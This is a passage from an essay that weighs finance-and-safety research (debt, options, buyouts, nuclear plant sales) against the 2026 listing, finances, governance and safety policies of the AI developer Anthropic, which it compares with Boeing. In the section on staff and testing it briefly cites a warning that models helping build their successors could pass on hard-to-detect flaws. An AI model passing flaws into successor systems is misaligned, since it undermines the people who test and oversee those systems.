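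Rose's results imply that airlines in serious financial trouble should be the most dangerous, while Madsen's imply that they should be among the safest. Both could be right about the years they studied, because the studies cover different periods and deregulation in 1978 changed the industry a great deal. Neither studied aircraft manufacturers.

In the largest study of company finances and workplace injuries, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury surveys from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 listed companies. When a company's debt rose by about 22 percent of its assets, injuries were 5.6 percent higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5 percent higher. Debt in later years didn't predict injuries, which suggests the debt came first.

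However, companies choose how much to borrow, and a badly run company may both borrow too much and injure more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that gave some companies cash, or took it away, for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows their estimates for a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6 percent of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect on injuries |
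|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt falling due lost cash | 11.9% more |
| Oil-price changes, 2002–09 | Oil companies gained cash as prices rose | 8.4% fewer at their non-oil workplaces |

These are large changes in cash flow, and the actual changes were smaller. The tax holiday brought in a bit over a quarter of that amount, so the fall in injuries that Cohn and Wardlaw measured was about 2.4 percent. The oil comparison covers only 19 companies. The credit-crisis comparison is the weakest, because injury trends at the two groups of companies already differed before the crisis. The paper's figures for it also imply an increase of about 9 percent, not 11.9 percent. Still, all three results point the same way, and it would be an odd coincidence if three unrelated events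 all produced errors in the same direction.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies paying higher dividends had fewer injuries. This counts against the view that payouts to shareholders are dangerous in themselves, but it doesn't show that dividends are harmless, because companies with money to spare can afford both dividends and safety. Payouts funded by borrowing are more worrying because they add debt. Boeing's debt rose during its buybacks, but the company hardly resembled those that were hurting workers because they had run out of money.

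Lenders can also demand cuts. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) studies companies that broke a condition of their loans, which gives the lender a say in how the borrower runs its business. It reports that injuries to ordinary employees rose under this pressure. A company with no public shareholders could face the same demands from its bank.

### Debt and product recalls

Recalls are closer to Boeing's case than injuries are, because they involve dangers to customers. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, or a greater risk of going bust, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To check that the debt wasn't merely a sign of bad management, they used sudden drops in cash flow across whole industries.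 They also found that companies with a lot of debt falling due when the financial crisis began went on to have more recalls.

A company may have few recalls because its products are safe or because it chooses not to announce recalls of dangerous ones. The American Marketing Association's *The Boeing Lesson* (2024) describes a study, covering more than 30 years, of state laws that make it harder for shareholders to sue managers. Companies incorporated in states with these laws were almost 30 percent less likely to announce a recall, even after the researchers allowed for possible improvements in quality.

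This probably doesn't undermine the finding about debt. Xie (2021) found in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* that car manufacturers delayed safety recalls when they had debt coming due. If indebted companies tend to delay recalls, their recall counts make them look safer than they are. Delay might also help explain why their recalls are more severe, since the companies keep selling the defective product in the meantime.

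The study of lawsuits also suggests that shareholders can push a company towards safety if they can punish managers for hiding a defect. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors over safety, but only after the first crash.

### Paying chief executives in stock options

A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose a chief executive has options on 10,000 shares at $100. If the price rises to $130, the options are worth $300,000. If it falls to $70, she lets them lapse and loses nothing, while a shareholder who owns 10,000 shares loses $300,000. Boards use options to make cautious executives take more risks.

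Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame studied whether those risks include unsafe products. They followed 386 chief executives of listed companies between 2004 and 2011, and compared the share of each executive's pay that came as options over two years with the company's recalls in the following year (Gilroy, 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). The companies made food, drinks and medical devices, and the researchers counted recalls in the Food and Drug Administration's two more serious classes (NC State ERM Initiative, *Throwing Caution to the Wind*).

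Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options later had more product recalls. The link was strongest for new chief executives, while founders were "more or less immune". Wowak suggests that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. He also says that options aren't always to blame for a recall.

The researchers couldn't assign pay plans at random, so the result may partly reflect which companies use options. A board that wants many new products quickly might offer its chief executive more options, and new products probably go wrong more often than old ones. The study also left out restricted stock, which executives receive only after staying for some years or meeting a target, and which loses value if the share price falls. Boeing paid Dennis Muilenburg in both options and stock awards, so the finding applies to only part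 of his pay.

### Taking a company off the stock market

All of these companies could have problems with cash or targets that have little to do with being listed on the stock market. The best way to isolate the effect of being listed is to compare the same workplaces before and after their company leaves the market.

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and hope to sell them at a profit several years later. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injuries after buyouts of listed American companies, although people who worry about the influence of finance on safety would probably expect a rise. Injuries fell by 11 to 15 percent, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*.

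Government safety violations also fell after the buyouts. Because violations don't depend only on what employees tell their managers, this is some evidence that the new owners didn't simply frighten workers out of reporting injuries. The researchers also found that the job cuts were concentrated in the safer workplaces, which makes it less likely that injuries fell because the new owners closed or outsourced the dangerous jobs.

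An earlier draft of *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018) reported that injuries didn't fall in the same way when private equity firms bought companies that were already private. If the new owners were just better managers, safety should have improved at public and private companies alike. The draft linked the difference to relief from the stock market's pressure for short-term results, which fits Caskey and Ozel's findings on forecasts.

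The buyouts still aren't a random sample. Private equity firms pick companies they think they can improve, and a listed company that accepts an offer may have been unusually badly run. The finding also doesn't mean that other listed companies would become safer if private equity firms bought them.

The fall in injuries under private equity owners only partly supports the argument about Boeing. It suggests that the stock market can make workplaces more dangerous. An owner who plans to sell in five years has less reason to save money on training this quarter. But private equity owners care about returns at least as much as public shareholders do, so the result is also evidence that shareholder-value management doesn't always damage safety. The owners even seem to have gained from the improvement, because companies where injuries fell further were more likely to return to the stock market later.

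Being listed also has advantages for safety. A listed company must disclose more, gets more attention from the press and can usually raise money more easily in a bad year. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, particularly where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers at these companies were also more likely to talk about safety on calls with investors. In a doctoral thesis, Zhang (2025) found more injuries at companies whose shareholders were distracted.

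These results and Caskey and Ozel's can all be true, though they seem to conflict. Analysts may make a company safer in most years by asking about accidents, while their forecasts make it more dangerous in years when it is a cent short of them. Larger companies also attract more analysts and, in Cohn and Wardlaw's data, have fewer injuries, so the result depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of analysts from the effect of size.

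### Selling nuclear plants to profit-seeking owners

The most striking evidence against the idea that profit undermines safety comes from nuclear power. As American states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

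*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in several safety measures at the reactors that were sold with changes at the rest. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants also generated more electricity. Hausman was more cautious in an article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), where she wrote that safety hadn't deteriorated and may have improved.

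Her explanation is that a plant selling into a competitive market earns money only while it is running, so its owner has a good reason to avoid safety incidents. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour, each day that a fault keeps it shut costs the owner $960,000 in sales. A utility with regulated prices has less at stake, because regulators set its rates to cover its expected costs.

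A price-regulated utility still seeks profit, as PG&E's savings on inspections showed. The sales of nuclear plants changed what the owners had to do to earn a profit, and in this case profit was closely tied to safe operation. That link is much weaker in aircraft design, where the manufacturer can deliver hundreds of aircraft and collect the money before a flaw becomes apparent.

The new owners may also have been better at running reactors, in which case the improvement came from skill as much as from incentives. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai raised several problems with Hausman's study when they tried to replicate it, and she responded in *Comment* (2019). Because the result is disputed, the evidence that safety got no worse is stronger than the evidence that it improved. Her measures also could not show whether meltdowns became more or less likely, because none of the reactors had one.

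### Why injuries may not predict disasters

Nearly all of this research measures injuries to workers rather than the safety of the products they make. The injuries in Cohn and Wardlaw's data are mostly sprains, bruises, cuts and fractures, and their leading causes are falls, overexertion and contact with objects. Measures that prevent such injuries may do nothing for product safety. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, reduced collisions in one factory by limiting forklifts to four miles an hour, but a rule like that would not have fixed MCAS, which endangered people on Boeing's aircraft rather than workers in its factories.

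Managers also find out about one kind of danger much sooner than the other. If a company cuts training and injuries rise, the manager sees it in the next year's figures. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, with a lot of assumptions, that each injury also costs a company about $99,000. A company that stops looking for worn hooks or checking its failure analyses may see no change in its figures for years, and may even look better run because it has saved money.

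Disasters are too rare for researchers to study them directly instead of injuries. Suppose a typical company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and that pressure to meet a target raises the chance by 12 percent, as it seems to do for injuries. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need more than a million company-years with the pressure and as many without it. Caskey and Ozel's 868 companies could supply at most 8,680 company-years over ten years, with about nine disasters among them. Even if the pressure doubled the risk, researchers would need about 47,000 company-years in total.

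Researchers can also study near misses, which are more common than accidents. Airlines in Rose's sample reported 87 incidents per million departures in the 1980s but had only about three accidents. But incident counts depend on someone reporting them. Higher profits went with fewer reported incidents at small airlines and more at large ones. The large airlines may have become more dangerous as their profits rose, or they may have become more willing to report. Rose's figures also imply that international flights had almost no incidents, which she thinks is at least partly because the FAA found it harder to notice unreported ones abroad.

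Some of the same decisions, such as hurrying, skipping training and putting off repairs, could still cause both injuries to mechanics and disasters for passengers. Rose made a similar assumption when she combined fatal and non-fatal airline accidents, arguing that both probably have the same causes and that whether an accident is fatal is often a matter of luck. Her argument is convincing for two accidents involving aircraft in flight, but much less so for a sprained back and a flaw in flight-control software.

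Studies that measure a whole company's cash or debt will also miss the pressure on a department with a tight budget inside a rich company. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. Managers under pressure to cut costs had decided not to replace a worn valve, and investigators partly blamed that decision. BP, one of the world's largest oil companies, could have afforded a new valve, just as PG&E could have afforded a longer inspection.

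None of this research measures buybacks directly, and the effects it finds are modest. Suppose the 12 percent increase in injuries applied equally to air crashes. Of every 112 crashes at companies under pressure to meet a target, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the pressure caused any given crash would be about 11 percent. The effect could be much larger at a particular company, and Boeing's promises to investors lasted for years, not just until the next earnings report. Even so, someone who thinks financial pressure probably caused the MAX crashes has to rely mostly on Boeing's own records.

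## Growth pressure at AI developers and cost pressure at industrial firms

Most of the financial pressure described so far was to spend less. PG&E saved on inspections, railroads laid off staff, and Boeing put off designing a new aircraft. Anthropic, by contrast, is spending heavily. Investors value it at roughly 40 times its sales over the past year because they expect those sales to keep growing very fast. Its managers therefore have much more to gain from releasing a better model sooner than from saving money on an old one.

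### The listings

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 range it had proposed eight days earlier. The company and its founders sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Seven technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Korea Times. The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* valued the company at about $1.3 trillion at the close, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued.

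Its revenue in the 12 months to September was about $35 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The closing value was 37 times that revenue on the first count and 51 times on the second. Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four, which better reflects how fast the company is growing, lowers the multiples to 19 and 27.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, set the previous record in June. It raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and extra shares later brought the total raised to $85.7 billion, according to The Tech Portal. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, plans to list in 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called going public this year "ill-advised", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

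Alphabet and Meta develop AI inside listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising. If their next model is late, they lose a smaller share of their revenue than Anthropic would, because Anthropic gets substantially all its revenue from AI. Advertising can also pay for their research in the meantime. But a rich parent company doesn't guarantee that a unit has enough time or money, as PG&E's hurried inspections showed. Alphabet also has to persuade investors to fund its AI work, for which it announced plans to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

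The pressure to grow began well before Anthropic listed. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and its long-term computing commitments had passed $417 billion by early 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI competes for the same customers and also has to show investors that it is growing. A listing adds a daily share price and quarterly results that analysts compare with their forecasts. Caskey and Ozel found that injuries were higher at companies that only just met their forecasts. They weren't studying AI developers, but the finding is a reason to worry about the effect of a listing.

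### What investors are paying for

Anthropic has a growth valuation, meaning its share price rests mainly on expected growth, not present profit. Suppose Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors value the company at 20 times that profit. To be worth $1.8 trillion, it would need revenue of $360 billion a year, more than five times its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Reaching that would take about two and a half years if revenue doubles every year, but more than nine if it grows by 20 percent a year. An investor who expects the slower growth should pay much less today, even though Anthropic's current results are the same in either case.

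In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue had grown about 45 percent in three months, after growing more than 140 percent in the previous three. The investors had thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, but they then lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. For almost any aircraft manufacturer, 45 percent growth in a full year would be an excellent result. Rising interest rates and doubts about AI spending were also making investors nervous, so the slowdown probably doesn't explain the whole fall in their estimates.

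Such a fall would reduce the personal wealth of Anthropic's leaders. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 1 percent change in the share price is worth about $1.5 billion to them. That is much more than Boeing paid Dennis Muilenburg, though he received his stock as pay and they hold theirs as founders. Wowak and his colleagues found no clear link between stock options and product recalls among founders, which is mildly reassuring.

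### The third quarter and the computing commitments

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The operating result is a better guide to the business than the net loss of $23.29 billion, which mostly reflects an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed from investors who could take shares instead of repayment, and as the company became more valuable, it had to record the rising value of those shares as a loss.

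Anthropic's operating loss came mainly from $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity on multiyear contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Anthropic paid the higher price, whereas a company trying to protect its margin might have limited its sales or delayed some research until it could get cheaper capacity.

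By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, under contracts running as late as 2045. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under contracts without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Anthropic can end some of these contracts early. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) mentions a deal to rent capacity from SpaceX until 2029, which Anthropic can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. But Reuters calculated that about 80 percent of an earlier $518 billion total was in contracts that Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay for whether or not it used the capacity, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*.

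About $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. That is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at the third-quarter rate, so the company must keep growing to pay these bills and its staff out of sales. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion for itself, before fees. Together these would cover more than three years of bills at the first year's rate.

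### Boeing and Anthropic compared

| | Boeing, 2013 to 2019 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Free cash flow rose from $6.9 billion in 2015 to $13.6 billion in 2018 | Revenue in the first nine months was about 12 times that of a year earlier |
| Operating margin | 15.6% in the airliner division, late 2018 | 8% in the second quarter, −3% in the third |
| Payouts to shareholders | $60.7 billion | No dividend expected "in the foreseeable future" |
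| Research spending | $6.0 billion on commercial aircraft, 2013 to 2015 | Part of about $19 billion spent on compute in nine months |
| Fixed obligations | $13.8 billion of debt at the end of 2018, plus supplier contracts | $895.4 billion of commitments, some of which it can cancel |
| Customers' cost of switching | High: one rival, long waits for delivery, pilots to retrain | Low: several rivals, and many customers can leave at any time |
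| Product life | Decades | Over 80% of quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old |

(The statement about dividends comes from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The compute figure covers serving customers as well as research, so it overstates what Anthropic spends on new models, although it also leaves out researchers' pay.)

The payouts row shows the clearest difference. Boeing's critics say it gave shareholders money it should have spent on a new aircraft. Anthropic's shareholders have just given it more than $100 billion, and they want it to spend the money on new products. Anyone who expects Anthropic to repeat Boeing's mistakes therefore has to identify a cause other than buybacks.

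The two companies also receive their money at different times. Airlines paid Boeing deposits years before it delivered their aircraft, and it had a backlog of thousands of orders. Anthropic commits to capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Meta and Microsoft, both significant customers, have been using more of their own AI tools, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*.

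Customers can leave easily, but so far most have bought more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A developer that stops improving its model therefore soon has to charge much less for it.

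### What a delay costs

If a company's revenue grows by a fraction *g* each year and a delay pushes all of that growth back by *d* years, its revenue at any later date is lower by a fraction 1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*d*). If revenue doubles every year, a six-month delay lowers it by 1 − 2^(−0.5), or 29 percent.

| Yearly growth | Revenue lost, one-month delay | Revenue lost, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
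| 5% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 100% (doubling) | 5.6% | 29% |
| 1,100% (12-fold) | 19% | 71% |

A manager at a company that is doubling loses more from one extra month of testing than a manager at a company growing by 5 percent loses from six.

A company's growth rate affects whether its manager gains more from cutting costs or from releasing a product sooner. Suppose two companies each have revenue of 100 and make a profit of 10 on every 100 of extra sales. Each can either cut costs by 2 or release its next product six months earlier. At the company growing 5 percent a year, the cut adds 2 to profit, while the earlier release adds about 2.5 to revenue and only 0.25 to profit, so the manager cuts costs. At the company that doubles every year, the earlier release adds 41 to revenue and 4.1 to profit, about twice as much as the cut. That manager would pay more to finish sooner, roughly as Anthropic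 did when it bought expensive short-term compute.

The calculation exaggerates what a delay would cost Anthropic, because it assumes no growth until the next model is released. Customers would keep using the old model and finding more work for it. The 80 percent figure also needs care, because it partly reflects customers moving from one Claude model to a better one, and many of them would have stayed with the old one if the new one had been late. Customers who leave for a competitor can also return easily. Mowshowitz says people disliked several of Anthropic's models this year while OpenAI had an impressive one, but he expects growth to recover after Anthropic releases a better Claude.

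The calculation understates the cost of delay for Boeing. An airline that buys Airbus narrow-bodies trains its pilots on them and may fly them for decades, so a manufacturer that is six months too late to compete for a large order can lose the customer for a generation. Boeing was growing slowly, but it still hurried to announce the 737 MAX within weeks of losing part of American Airlines' order.

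A delay would also cost less if competitors waited too, which is part of the commercial case for the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei called for in September. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down much on its own. Even if every developer slowed down, Anthropic would still have to pay for compute, about $35 billion over six months if its payments over the coming year are evenly spread.

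### Schedule pressure

Schedule pressure is the most direct link between AI developers and Boeing, whose MAX managers kept a countdown clock. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. If each model needs the same number of weeks of testing, testing now takes up about twice the share of the time between releases.

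Anthropic also tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't accept such limits, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Most of its revenue comes from recent models, so slower gains would mean lower sales. The warning is unusually plain for a company with shares to sell, and investors can't later claim they weren't told that safety work could hold back growth.

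However, lawyers list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic has ever skipped a test to meet a deadline, or that it will accept slower growth. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that its capabilities could outpace safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release Anthropic's systems. The best test of that promise would be whether Anthropic postpones a release for safety reasons while a competitor is ahead.

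### Moving people and computers from testing to release

A growing company can weaken its safety work without cutting the safety budget. Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in a year while its staff grew by about 170 percent, to 5,300, so annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. The engineers who understand a new model well enough to look for dangerous behaviour could probably also help fix whatever is delaying its release. If a manager moved ten of them to that work for the last three weeks before a deadline, the accounts wouldn't show it, because nobody would lose a job and spending wouldn't change.

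Safety tests also compete for compute with work that earns revenue. Anthropic told investors that it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing power. At that average rate, a safety test that uses $10 million of compute takes up capacity that could have earned $17 million. The true figure may be higher, because the average includes compute for training, which earns nothing until the model is on sale. A test displaces revenue only when the company has no capacity to spare, and in the third quarter Anthropic was paying a premium to get more.

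AI may ease the staff shortage. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A company that can automate programming can probably automate some testing. But Anthropic also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and a testing system built by the same models might miss those flaws too.

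Boeing's closest experiences of growth pressure were the production breakdown of 1997 and the rapid increase in output before the door-plug blowout. Both are better guides to the dangers of rapid growth than the company's $43 billion in share buybacks.

### When growth slows

A growth company with large fixed bills can come under cost pressure quickly. Suppose a developer expects revenue of 200 next year. It has committed to pay 120 for compute and plans to spend 50 on staff and everything else, leaving a profit of 30. If revenue reaches only 150, it loses 20. If the compute bill fell in proportion to revenue, the developer would still make a profit of 10. But the bill is fixed, so to break even it has to cut its other spending by 40 percent, and that spending includes the salaries of the people who test its models.

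Anthropic itself says that slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of defaults, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If that happened, its managers would face cost and growth pressure at once, since they would need to save money and quickly produce a better model to win customers back. Cutting testing would be an obvious way to save both money and time.

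Anthropic's cash makes this unlikely in the next year or two, and it could sell more shares if investors still believed in its prospects. But investors would be least willing to buy after disappointing growth, when the company would most need the money. Amodei told CNBC that he hopes Anthropic will earn an investment-grade credit rating and that it would like to use debt in the future. If it does borrow, Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that injuries rose after companies took on more debt would become more relevant to Anthropic than any finding about buybacks.

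## Arguments over applying the Boeing lesson to a listed AI developer

Anthropic's managers would have financial reasons to cut testing if growth slowed, but people disagree about whether they would do it. Some think Boeing shows what to expect. Others think Anthropic's founders have enough control to resist, or that rivalry between AI developers is already so intense that a listing would change little.

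### The three positions

The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) directly compares AI developers to Boeing. The group says AI executives very likely mean what they say about safety. But when a launch date is close, "it is very tempting to take shortcuts", and a shortcut meant for one occasion can become a habit. Executives who hope to be remembered for a breakthrough have a further reason to hurry. The group cites, as an early sign of trouble, a researcher's complaint on leaving OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

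The article wrongly calls MCAS an autopilot, though MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off, and it treats Boeing's guilty plea as final, though a judge later rejected it. A bigger problem for its argument about shareholders is that private companies also have launch dates. The argument gives good reason to think AI developers could repeat Boeing's mistakes, but not that being listed makes this more likely.

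Anthropic's leaders think the company's structure will protect it. Daniela Amodei, its president, told CNBC that the founders wanted the duty to weigh profit against public benefit "baked into essentially our structure", according to the Los Angeles Times. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, hopes that a successful company obsessed with safety will start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its standards. Neither was answering a question about Boeing. Neither made the claim that Anthropic's investors, having bought the shares for growth, won't demand cuts like Boeing's, which is inferred from the company's finances.

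Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks listing could improve safety. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026), she argues that a catastrophic accident would wipe out the savings of ordinary people whose pensions hold the shares. They would therefore have a financial reason, which the public has so far lacked, to demand better safety practices.

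*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *TIME* that Anthropic saw little point in binding itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". He was defending a policy change that Anthropic had made while it was still private. If competition was enough to change a private company's policies, public shareholders may not add much pressure. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will make American developers rethink their own restrictions. Neither Kaplan nor Kreps concludes that listing is harmless.

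### Who controls Anthropic

Boeing's shares were spread among many investors, who could in principle have joined together to replace its directors. Anthropic's public shareholders can't do that, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the directors through a special share. Another special share, the single Class F share, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It belongs to a separate company in which each of the seven founders has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public shareholders can vote on these matters but can't outvote the founders. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further and says they will have "zero voice".

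This arrangement could last for decades. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that it ends only after fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 consecutive days, followed by a 450-day transition. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

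Anthropic's trust looks weaker than its power over the board suggests. Its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Anthropic had not published the agreement that sets out what the trust can compel when *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* appeared.

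Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think some weakness in the trust is desirable. They wrote before the prospectus was public, when a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that guardians who know investors can remove them will be careful not to go too far. Fried and Reiter cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning. Its independent directors stopped its ice cream from being licensed in Israel against the wishes of its owner, Unilever, which then granted the licence permanently. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have tried such guardians, too few to show whether the idea works.

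Boeing's executives adopted shareholder-value management without an investor revolt, so a defence against investors would not have addressed the cause. The important question about Anthropic is therefore what its founders will want. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, a syndicated column, points out that the founders' fortunes depend on growth. Former employees told the columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's prevailing view on existential risk. The column cites Meta as a precedent. Mark Zuckerberg still controlled the company after its 2012 listing, and while under pressure to grow every quarter, it changed its news feed in ways that the columnist says amplified divisive posts. The column doesn't establish that the pressure caused those changes, but Meta shows that a founder can control a company and still want what investors want.

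Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, which Boeing's lacked until 2019. Its two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The committee is an improvement, provided bad news reaches it. A similar committee at Boeing might not have heard about the problems with MCAS, because even the MAX's chief engineer didn't know how the system worked.

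The founders also can't use their votes to make investors buy new shares or employees stay. This may matter more than the voting rules, though none of these writers puts the point quite this way. Anthropic has enormous computing bills ahead and may need to raise more money, and many of its employees own shares. If the founders held back a model for a year and the share price halved, some of those employees might leave for a competitor that hadn't waited.

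A board with full legal authority may still be unable to enforce a decision that staff oppose. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part over safety. They had to take him back after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

### Listing or rivalry

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it made its most famous sacrifice for safety. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first Claude and decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. Dario Amodei had hoped to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and one began anyway. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

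In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which allowed it to train more powerful models only if it had adequate safeguards ready. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outpaced its safeguards. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if competitors didn't match them. A second version replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones in October 2024, and SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

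On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding. According to the newsletter Memorandum, a weaker source, a pause now requires both that Anthropic lead the field and that the catastrophic risk be material. If that is right, the company has no duty to pause when it is behind a competitor, which is probably when it would be most tempted to rush.

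Anthropic argues in its defence that a company that pauses alone leaves the lead to developers with weaker protections. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any of its existing safeguards, and thought an honest limit was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. It also warned that developers who had copied the original policy might now copy the retreat.

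*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts more of the blame on investors, pointing out that each weakening of the policy came at a higher valuation. This is poor evidence, because Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026, so a change at almost any time would have come at a higher valuation than the last. Competitors' models were also improving throughout that period. The essay's stronger argument is that investors who had just put in $30 billion expected growth that a pause would have interrupted.

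The removal of the pledge shows that a developer without public shareholders can retreat from a safety commitment, but not that listing is irrelevant. Anthropic confidentially filed to go public on 1 June, a little over three months after the removal, so its managers may already have been thinking about how a pledge to stop would look in a prospectus.

In the same month, Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing to let the US military use Claude without restrictions. It ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and lost a $200 million contract. It told a court that the government's response had put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. Even so, its valuation more than doubled by late May.

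The essay's explanation is that customers and investors can reward a refusal they can see, but not caution in a training decision they never hear about. Similarly, Boeing's airline customers could compare the MAX's price and fuel consumption with the A320neo's, but they didn't know that MCAS depended on a single sensor.

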